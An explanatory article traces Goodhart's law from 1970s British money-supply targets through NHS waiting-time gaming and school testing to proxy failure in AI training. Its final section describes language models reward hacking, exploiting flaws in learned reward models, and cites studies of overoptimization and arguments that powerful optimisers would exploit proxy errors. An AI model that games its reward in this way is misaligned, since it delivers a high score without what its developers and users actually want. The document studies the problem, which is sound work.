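# Goodhart's law: from monetary policy to proxy failure in AI alignment

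## Britain's money supply and the origin of the law

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people use it to try to control events. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985 and made the remark, half as a joke, at a conference in 1975. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Economists and critics of public management have cited the law for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now cite it too, because training an AI system usually means raising a score that rarely matches exactly what the designers want.

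The British case has the same parts as the later ones. A goal is what someone wants, and a proxy is something measurable that stands in for the goal because the two have moved together. In Britain the goal was low inflation and the proxy was the quantity of money in the economy. A proxy becomes a target when someone rewards people or machines for improving it, or when a government stakes its reputation on it, as Britain's did after 1976.

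### What the Bank estimated in 1970

In the late 1960s most economists at the Bank of England doubted that the quantity of money mattered much. They thought people could hold so many close substitutes for money that limiting its supply would achieve little. Monetarists, led by Milton Friedman in Chicago, believed the opposite. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to Britain after the devaluation of 1967 and wanted limits on credit in return, held a milder form of the monetarist view. Much of the dispute was about whether the demand for money was predictable, and Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the Bank gave him the job of finding out.

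A demand-for-money function is an equation for how much money people want to hold. Its simplest form is

M = a₀ + a₁Y + a₂r + u

where M is the stock of money, Y is national income, r is the interest rate on some other asset and u is an error term. Theory makes a₁ positive, since people with larger incomes make larger payments, and a₂ negative, since cash earns nothing while the other asset earns r. If the coefficients hold steady, officials can use the equation in two ways. They can read unusual growth in money as a sign about spending, and they can work out what interest rate would slow that growth down.

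In *The importance of money* (1970), Goodhart and Crockett fitted this equation to quarterly British figures from 1955 to 1969. The simple form failed, and the interest-rate coefficient often had the wrong sign. They then allowed for delay by assuming that each quarter people close only a fixed share of the gap between the money they have and the money they want. With this change, the equations accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the money stock, and higher interest rates went with smaller holdings. But the close fit made the theory look better supported than it was, because money and income both rose through the whole period, and any two rising series will match closely. When they used quarterly changes instead of levels, the equations never explained more than 22 per cent of the variation. For the broadest measure of money, they had only 26 quarters of data.

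They also gave a warning more exact than the later law. Past statistical relationships depended on what the authorities had been trying to do at the time, and if the authorities changed "the rules of the game", those relationships "might cease to apply".

The Bank had to choose which measure of money to watch. Narrow money, or M1, is cash plus current accounts. Broad money, or M3, adds deposits that pay interest. (In 1977 officials took foreign-currency deposits out of M3 and called the result £M3, a label Goodhart also uses for earlier years.) *Does the money supply really matter*, a 1973 Bank of England speech, conceded that there was "no absolute answer" to the question of what counts as money. Both measures had looked stable in the estimates, and the Bank chose broad money for an accounting reason. Because bank deposits are matched by bank lending, the growth of broad money equals government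 borrowing, minus government debt sold to the public outside the banks, plus bank lending to the private sector, plus inflows from abroad. Broad money, unlike M1, therefore let officials set out the budget deficit, bank lending and monetary growth in a single framework and defend it to Parliament and the markets, as Fforde (1982), who had run the Bank's domestic monetary policy, explained in *Setting monetary objectives*.

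### The breakdown of 1972–73

The Bank had restricted lending by the main banks almost continuously since 1939. The banks ran a cartel that fixed the interest they paid on deposits at two percentage points below the Bank's own rate. Goodhart's equation became an argument for ending both arrangements. If the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the Bank could control the money supply by changing them instead of rationing loans. The Treasury worried about a credit explosion but relented, and in September 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished the lending ceilings and the cartel.

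Broad money then grew far faster than the equation predicted, even though interest rates reached 13 per cent in the autumn of 1973. In 1974 the Bank published its own analysis of the failure, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. Hacche estimated the equations on data up to the reform and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 forecast was significantly too low in eight of those quarters, while the M1 forecast was significantly wrong in only two. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first quarter of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent and M3 by about 75 per cent.

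Goodhart attributed much of the difference to the reform. Banks that had paid a fixed rate now bid against one another for large deposits, and companies moved money out of other assets to take the better terms. Certificates of deposit, the tradable receipts that banks issued for such money, rose from about £420 million to £1,470 million in little more than a year. At times a large company could borrow from its bank at the best lending rate, deposit the money at a higher rate, and keep the difference. Such deals raised both lending and deposits without paying for any goods. The pattern of errors supports this account, since M1 contains none of the deposits that the banks were bidding for. The account is incomplete, though, because when Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation, the fit improved but part of the earlier error remained.

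The critics had a simpler explanation: policy had been too lax. They argued that the authorities had let the banks create more money than people wished to hold, and that the surplus had not yet fed into spending. *The Evolution of British Monetarism* (Davies, 2012) describes how the stockbroker Gordon Pepper blamed the Bank for failing to control lending and the government for its growing deficit. Hacche answered that a surplus of money should have shown up in M1 too, and that companies with unwanted cash would hardly have kept borrowing so heavily. His reply is a strong explanation of why the M3 equation failed while the M1 equation survived, but later events fitted the critics' view better. By the middle of 1975 inflation had reached 20 per cent or more, following the surge in broad money as they would have expected, and Goodhart later judged that policy had been "far too weak". Fforde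 pointed to the jump in energy prices and to wages linked to the price index as other causes. The growth of M3 may still have been a sign of coming inflation, which policy was meant to control, even though M3 no longer fitted the equation.

In 1972–73 M3 was the Bank's preferred indicator, but the government published no target for it until the autumn of 1976, which also complicates any account of this episode as a story about targets. Historians disagree about how far officials privately based policy on M3. Davies cites one who believes they had an unpublished objective from 1971 and another who finds no conversion to monetarism at the Bank. Either way, nobody was rewarding the banks for a particular M3 figure. Officials relied on a regularity to justify a reform, which then removed the conditions that had produced that regularity.

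### The remark in Sydney

In 1975 Goodhart presented a paper on these problems at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, and in 1984 he reprinted it as *Problems of Monetary Management*. He had noticed that demand-for-money equations had failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Almost everywhere, the worst failure involved the measure that the central bank had chosen to watch. In a footnote he offered "Goodhart's Law": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

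His 1997 memoir gives a stronger version, which drops "tend to" and says the regularity "will collapse". He never claimed much for either version. In the memoir he calls it a "jocular footnote". In his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation", and he lists other things that might have upset the equations in those years, including the oil shock and the boom and bust in property. The evidence came from a handful of countries going through the same upheaval at the same time, which is weak support for a law.

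### Broad money as a target

The real test began during the sterling crisis of 1976, when the Labour government published a target for broad money, largely to calm the financial markets. After winning the May 1979 election, the Conservatives made £M3 the centrepiece of their economic strategy. In March 1980 they announced that its growth would fall from 7–11 per cent in 1980/81 to 4–8 per cent in 1983/84. The Bank, Goodhart included, had warned them that the link between £M3 and incomes was too weak to support such a strategy.

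By then the figure was misleading, because of a device that Goodhart had helped to design. At the end of 1973 the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates. The Bank responded with the "corset", a limit on how fast each bank's interest-bearing deposits could grow. It worked well the first time. When the Bank brought it back later in the decade, the banks had learned to arrange credit that stayed off their balance sheets, for instance by guaranteeing short-term bills that companies then sold to investors. Borrowers still got their money, but £M3 looked smaller, an effect Fforde called "cosmetic". This is gaming, which means improving the target in ways that do nothing for the goal.

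In October 1979 the government abolished exchange controls, which let banks and their customers avoid the corset by doing business abroad. The corset now had little purpose, and it was ended in the summer of 1980. Goodhart and his colleagues expected the hidden business to return to the banks and raise £M3 by a little over 2 per cent in June. It rose by nearly 5 per cent, about half of what the target allowed for the whole year. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, heard the news on holiday in Switzerland and came home unsure, by Goodhart's account, "whether the Bank were fools or knaves".

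£M3 went on growing too fast, which, taken at face value, meant that interest rates should rise further. Almost all the other evidence suggested the opposite. The pound had soared, industry was in a steep recession, and inflation was starting to fall. A study by the economist Jürg Niehans, which Thatcher's adviser Alan Walters had encouraged, found that policy had if anything been too tight, judging by narrow measures of money. Narrow money served here as a held-out measure, a second measure of the same goal that nobody rewards and that can show whether the target still tracks the goal. It was an imperfect one. Fforde thought M1 had lately been no better than M3 as a guide to income, and that new research on the same data could overturn any such finding.

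The government cut interest rates from 17 per cent to 12 per cent between July 1980 and March 1981, while £M3 was still above its target range. By 1982 it had a single range for three measures of money, to be considered alongside the exchange rate and other evidence. Inflation fell about as fast as ministers had wanted, so they achieved much of the target's purpose despite missing it, but with heavy losses of output and jobs. Fforde saw some value in the exercise, since a firm monetary target had let the government break with the past without publishing aims for unemployment. Central bankers elsewhere had similar trouble, and one Canadian governor supposedly said, "We did not leave the monetary aggregates; they left us". Goodhart credits the line to John Crow in his memoir and to Gerald Bouey in his encyclopedia entry.

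### The Lucas critique

A year after the Sydney conference, the American economist Robert Lucas published a more rigorous argument about the same problem, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists estimate their equations from the behaviour of people who have planned around the policy in force at the time. If the policy changes, those people will change their plans, so the old equations cannot forecast what the new policy will do.

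Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique overlap heavily, but Lucas reasoned from a theory of how people decide, while Goodhart generalised from a few equations that had stopped working. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that, in Lucas's version, forecasts may survive a change of policy if the model already includes how rational people will react to it. This makes Goodhart's version more pessimistic. Goodhart thinks his law is also somewhat broader, because it covers the authorities' behaviour. Officials who have set a target want to report success, and may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

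Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, apply this reasoning to prediction algorithms. They show that a common family of regression methods becomes biased when trained on unmanipulated data if people can later alter their inputs at a known cost. They propose judging each candidate formula, during training, on the inputs people would present if that formula were in use.

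### From money to every measure

Goodhart's remark was about a relationship between statistics, but the popular version is about measures of any kind. It came out of an argument over British universities. From 1986 public funding bodies graded departments on their research and used the grades to share out money, and in the 1990s inspectors began to grade teaching as well. Keith Hoskin, who studied the history of accounting and examinations, wrote in 1996 that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, and called this Goodhart's law. Strathern reworded it the following year in *"Improving Ratings"*, an essay on university audit, and most people now quote her wording.

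Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects that grade, the less it distinguishes one student from another. This can happen without anyone cheating, and it doesn't involve an equation that stops working. Following Hoskin, she attributed the problem to the habit of treating a mark as both a record of what people have done and a statement of what they ought to do.

Strathern's wording made the idea much easier to apply outside monetary policy, where the American psychologist Donald Campbell had already given a similar warning about social statistics. It also made the idea harder to test. An economist can check Goodhart's version by estimating an equation before and after a change of policy, as Hacche did. Strathern's version doesn't specify what the measure was good for, how much of that value it loses, or how much pressure on the measure it takes before the loss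 begins.

### Four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms that the one name had covered.

- **Regressional:** a proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks the cases with the highest proxy scores also picks those with lucky noise. The goal turns out lower than the score suggested, even if nobody has done anything wrong.
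- **Extremal:** the proxy and the goal moved together over the ordinary range of experience. Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard someone pushes the proxy, can carry it to extreme values where the old relationship no longer holds.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal moved together without the proxy causing the goal, so acting on the proxy leaves the goal where it was. Steele's illustration is a government that notices that sales of wedding rings predict births, and restricts the sale of rings to slow population growth.
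- **Adversarial:** other people, with aims of their own, learn which proxy matters and arrange their behaviour around it.

The causal variant fits the British case best. Broad money had tracked incomes partly because people with more to spend kept more in the bank. After 1971 higher deposit rates raised those balances, and later the corset held them down, but both changes affected spending much less than the old relationship implied. The banks' escape from the corset also fits the adversarial variant, although they wanted profitable business and had no interest in the £M3 figure itself. The pattern Goodhart noticed abroad may also have a regressional element. If central banks chose whichever measure had fitted best in the past, that fit would have been partly luck, and they could have expected it to weaken even before they tried to control the measure.

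## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Unlike the banks of the 1970s, which had no stake in the money-supply figures, English hospital managers in the 2000s could lose their jobs over a waiting-time figure. The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, and for decades it had rationed care through long queues. In 2000 Tony Blair's Labour government set out to shorten them. It wanted patients to get prompt, good care, and it used waiting time as the proxy.

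Emergency departments, known in Britain as A&E, had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. The government phased this limit in, and from 2004 departments had to meet it for 98 per cent of patients. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. For planned treatment, such as a hip replacement, the government set a maximum wait of 18 months by March 2001 and cut it in steps to six months by the end of 2005.

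From 2001 the Department of Health published a rating of zero to three stars for every NHS trust, an organisation that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service. The rating depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of trusts that did badly risked being fired, while trusts that did well got more freedom from central control and could keep some of their surpluses. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning.

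Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in A&E, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services still reached only 40 per cent of urgent calls in time. Once the target counted towards star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over a year for planned treatment, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings.

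### How trusts gamed the targets

Trusts supplied much of the data the government used to judge them, and nobody audited it systematically, so Bevan and Hood had to piece together evidence of gaming from inspections, surveys and official inquiries. In the studies they collected, between 7 and 33 per cent of trusts had gamed a target, but Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was overall.

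Inspectors detected manipulation by plotting ambulance services' response times. The number of calls should tail off unevenly as times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes. In a third of ambulance trusts, they found evidence that staff had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit. Services also had some say over which calls counted as life-threatening. The share they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, too wide a range to reflect differences in how ill people were.

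Doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association said that hospitals brought in extra A&E staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period. Inspectors found that some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which left fewer ambulances for new emergencies. Another target required emergency patients to reach a hospital bed within 12 hours, and one response was to move trolleys into hallways and call them beds.

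In 2001 Parliament's auditors reported that nine trusts had improperly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Four of the trusts had found the problem themselves, and in the other five it came out only under pressure from outsiders. Spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 found deliberate misreporting at three. Star ratings cannot explain all of this, because they began in 2001, and by then some trusts had been altering their lists for three years or more.

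In the worst case of harm that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Incident forms that staff filled in when patients were harmed showed that at least 25 people had lost their vision over two years. An audit of the waiting-time data would have missed this because the figures for new appointments were accurate.

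Patient surveys measured waits independently of the official figures. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of patients waited no more than four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients reported waits that short, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the rise of eight percentage points suggests that waits did get shorter, even if the official figure was too high. Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them harder to game, with independent audits of the data, random inspections and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure.

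### Why effort shifts

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, had explained cases like the eye hospital. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Effort on one task makes effort on the others more tiring. Rewarding the measured tasks therefore draws effort away from the rest, even if the worker cares about all of them.

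A made-up example shows how this works. A doctor spends *a* hours a day on first appointments, which her managers count, and *b* hours on follow-ups, which they don't. She wants her patients to do well, so an hour of either is worth 6 to her, and the managers add a bonus of *w* for each hour of first appointments. Her work gets more tiring as the hours add up, at a cost of ½(a² + b² + ab). She chooses the hours that maximise

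(6 + w)a + 6b − ½(a² + b² + ab)

She does best when the gain to her from a little more of either task equals the added burden. This gives a = 4 + 4w/3 and b = 4 − 2w/3. If patients need both kinds of appointment, a simple measure of the benefit to them is a × b.

| Bonus per hour (w) | First appointments (a) | Follow-ups (b) | Total hours | Benefit to patients (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
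| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

The bonus is the optimisation pressure. A small bonus helps because the doctor works longer and neglects little. Doubling it eliminates the gain, and at the highest bonus she works a 12-hour day that does her patients no good. Managers who looked only at first appointments would think every increase had worked.

This is why Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives, or none, can be best. But the result depends on how the tasks combine. If an hour spent on either task did the same good regardless of the time spent on the other, the benefit would depend only on the total hours, and the largest bonus would be best. Researchers have to examine the work a real target leaves out to find out whether the target does harm.

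### England compared with Scotland

Scotland had the same health policy as England until it took control of its own health service in 1999, and it did not adopt the English regime. In *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared how waits for planned treatment changed in the two countries, so that anything affecting both equally would cancel out. Relative to Scotland, the proportion of English patients on the list who had waited over six months fell by about 20 per cent, the proportion who had waited over nine months by about 35 per cent, and the proportion who had waited over a year by about 60 per cent.

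They also found that Scotland's published figures were misleading. The figures showed almost nobody waiting over a year, but they excluded some patients, such as those who had postponed treatment or whose cases counted as low priority. In December 2002 the excluded patients made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting, and under English rules Scotland would have missed its target. Figures can evidently be unreliable even when a target is weakly enforced.

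In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, the same team (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) then looked for harm elsewhere in the hospital. They estimated that the regime cut the average wait by 13 days. The 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days, while the shortest waits rose by about a day. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more planned patients, without taking fewer emergencies or sending people home sooner. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, a large change against an average of 1.7 per cent.

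The targets probably did not cause that fall in deaths. When the researchers compared English hospitals, those with more patients about to exceed the limit went on to admit more people, but their death rates were no different. These hospitals also suspended or removed more patients from their lists, and some of those removed may never have been treated.

The evidence that targets shortened waits is strong, and Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, reached the same conclusion by comparing England with Wales. There is weaker evidence that nothing else suffered, because death rates are a crude measure of quality and would miss a patient who went blind waiting for a follow-up appointment. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions and closer attention to each hospital that came with them. NHS spending was also rising, but the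 effect on waits remained after the researchers allowed for this.

### The four-hour limit and deaths

The four-hour limit is harder to study because it covered every hospital in England and there are no systematic records of A&E waits from before 2004. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, instead used the pattern of waits under the limit, drawing on 24.7 million visits to major departments between 2011 and 2013. A graph of visit lengths has a tall spike just before four hours. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the visits that lasted under 3 hours or over 6 hours 40 minutes, and used it to estimate how many visits would have ended at each point in between without the limit.

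They estimated that the limit shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours but left before then because of it. They then compared deaths among patients who left in the hour before the limit with the number expected for the same mix of patients without it. Deaths were 14 per cent lower within 30 days, a drop of about 0.4 percentage points, and 3 per cent lower after a year.

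The limit also distorted doctors' decisions. They admitted about 12 per cent more of these patients to a ward, where the extra patients received little further treatment, so many of the admissions seem to have served only to meet the limit. Costs over the following month rose by about 5 per cent. The fall in deaths probably came from faster care, since deaths fell most for the conditions where waits fell most, and extra admissions made no apparent difference. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers acknowledged that this comparison does not prove cause and effect.

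The estimate of deaths assumes that the limit did not affect visits shorter than three hours and that the patients doctors hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed longer. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true benefit larger than the estimate. The method also takes as given the staff and computer systems hospitals had acquired since 2004, so it does not measure the full effect of introducing the limit.

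Bevan and Hood had counted an earlier version of the four-hour spike as a sign of gaming, like the one in the ambulance data. But Gruber and colleagues checked the recorded times for suspicious final digits and judged that fewer than 1 per cent of records were likely to be wrong. Most patients in the spike really had left A&E sooner. The four-hour target therefore only partly fits the popular version of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The figure became a worse description of emergency care, because it counted patients admitted only to stop the clock as successes, but it still worked as a target, since patients got faster care and more of them survived.

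### The four-hour target today

The government relaxed the requirement from 98 to 95 per cent in 2010, and hospitals last met it in 2013–14. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), performance fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and recovered only to 74.9 per cent by 2025–26. The official aim is now 85 per cent by 2028–29. The national figure combines minor-injury units, at about 96 per cent, with major departments, at 60.9 per cent.

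About 10 per cent of patients now spend 12 hours or more in A&E, up from about 3 per cent before the pandemic. A hospital gains nothing on the four-hour measure by hurrying someone who has already been there longer than that. The auditors attribute much of the problem to full wards. Bed occupancy has risen from 87 to 92 per cent since 2011–12, partly because patients who are well enough to go home are still in hospital. A&E staff can do little about that, whatever their incentives.

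In March 2026 NHS England offered trusts a share of £80 million for good or much improved A&E performance that month. The national figure reached 77.1 per cent, which NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026) described as the best since July 2021. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) argued that such schemes "paper over the cracks", and that the gains from a similar one in 2025 had faded within a month. This time the figure fell only slightly in April, to 76.9 per cent, according to NHS Providers, which represents the trusts. The bonus may not explain the improvement, though, because waits often get shorter between February and March, as the Nuffield Trust's *Consistent improvement needed after mixed progress during NHS 'sprint'* pointed out.

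### Campbell's law and the Chicago schools

The psychologist Donald Campbell had described the general problem in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell went further than Goodhart by predicting damage to the work itself as well as to the measure.

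Campbell's own example was school tests. He thought scores were a good guide to what children knew as long as teachers aimed for general competence, but that the scores would become a poor guide and the teaching would suffer once higher scores became the goal. He described a scheme in Texarkana, on the Texas–Arkansas border, that paid a private contractor according to how much pupils' scores improved. The contractor taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

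The economist Brian Jacob examined a much larger case in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005). In 1996 Chicago began to make pupils in some grades repeat the year if they scored too low on a reading and mathematics test, and to put schools with poor results on probation. Pupils also took a separate state test with much lower stakes, which gave Jacob a held-out measure of performance in the same subjects.

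Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply relative to Chicago's earlier trend and to other large Midwestern cities. The policy did not, however, improve younger pupils' scores on the state test. Jacob analysed the answers to individual questions and concluded that the gains came largely from skills specific to the high-stakes test and from pupils trying harder. The two tests did not cover exactly the same material, so pupils may have learned some things that were not on the state test. But schools also placed more children in special education and, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, spent less time on science and social studies, which had lower stakes.

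## Language models trained on predicted human approval

In Chicago, a separate state test showed how much of a rise in scores was real. Companies that train chatbots have no equally simple check, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. They train the model to raise a score that predicts human approval, and a computer can optimize that score much more intensively than any teacher or hospital manager could optimize theirs.

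### How the training works

A language model begins as a predictor of the next word in a vast collection of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and after that many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score, r. They usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

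P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means an 88 per cent chance that the person chooses A.

The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so training maximises

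average r − λ × KL

where λ sets the size of the penalty. KL divergence is a number for how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each of the trained model's answers has become, and average over those answers. If every answer it now gives has become ten times likelier, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

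The score can go wrong at two points. First, people choose answers that look good to them but may not be good. In a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a robot hand that learned from human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball. Second, the reward model predicts people's choices imperfectly because it has seen a limited number of them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward model compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number. Traits that often go with good answers, such as length or an authoritative tone, can then earn reward by themselves. When an AI system exploits such flaws to raise its score, researchers call it reward hacking.

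### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model is optimised more strongly against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3-family language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score as a held-out measure.

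They optimised in two ways. The first, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write n answers and selects the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the model unchanged but shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 when n is 1,000. The second, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself.

Either way, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in the gold score:

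- **Best of n:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much the gold score gains at first, and β how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. Their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Once a curve falls below zero, its formula implies a model worse than the one training started with.

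Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes, which is normally a reason for suspicion. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw, since it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start.

With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues also calculated that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with fresh comparisons and a new reward model for each, should add βd log k to the final score if α and β stay the same from round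 to round.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the early shortfall to regressional failure and most of the later decline to extremal failure, using Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. It describes adversarial failure as unlikely in the experiment because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy, and it warns that the curves might break down for models that were. The experiment treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, so it leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

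Later researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite work showing a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They also cite evidence that combining several reward models reduces the damage. Their own study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

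√(the smaller of log M and KL)

Under this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The formula also implies that the distance developers let a model move from its starting point should grow only as the logarithm of the amount of data. It fitted the results for the smallest proxy very well, but so did plain log M. Its derivation also assumes that the true values of answers follow independent normal distributions. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model, so they did not test the formula on a model that training had changed.

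### Why selection alone disappoints

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores would appear in any search, even one without a language model. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. This is regressional failure, and it happens even if each estimate is right on average. With three equally good options and errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The overestimate shrinks slowly when some options really are better. When the options' true values are one unit apart, it averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the original paper's figure of 0.22.

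Suppose that each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 options scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so each accounts on average for half of that score, and the option's true value is about 2.3.

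| Options searched | Winner's proxy score | Winner's expected true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching harder always helps, even though it makes the proxy overstate the winner's value by more. Anyone who knew the size of the errors could correct for this by halving every score, and the winner's value would then match its corrected score on average.

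This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but produces huge values far more often, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options typically scores in the hundreds, almost entirely because of its error. Its expected true value is less than 0.01. Choosing the higher-scoring of two options still helps a little, so as the number of options grows, the expected true value of the chosen one rises and then falls back towards the average.

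### How bad proxy failure gets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and expected much worse than disappointment. *Goodhart's Curse*, the article that sets out his idea, argues that a powerful AI system optimising a proxy for human values will tend to choose the options whose value the proxy most overstates. The search favours options whose value is hard to estimate. If five options are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five others lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by $100, the highest estimate will belong to a losing option about nine times in ten. A more capable system searches more options, so it can exploit smaller flaws in the proxy.

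The article argues that even if the system treated its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people value, the search would exploit any mistake in how the designers defined the uncertainty. But it concedes that nobody has worked out the exact conditions for the curse "in a convincing way". If the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, as in the table above, choosing the highest proxy score is still the best strategy.

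Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that loosening the KL penalty makes expected true value grow without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. But if the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some models score arbitrarily high on the proxy yet are no better than the starting model. The paper uses "catastrophic" to mean that all the benefit of optimisation is lost, which is milder than the harm Yudkowsky had in mind.

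They then tested two real reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random strings and chatbot-written texts, and most sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed. One set of random strings gave an ambiguous result. They also used an algorithm to search for strings with unusually high scores. The best string was so improbable that a chatbot producing it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the original, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers could observe only the scores, not the errors.

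The gold score in the 2022 experiment fell, even though light tails should help prevent this. The most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this independence assumption. For example, a reward model that has learned to give longer answers higher scores will keep doing so after extra length has begun to make answers worse.

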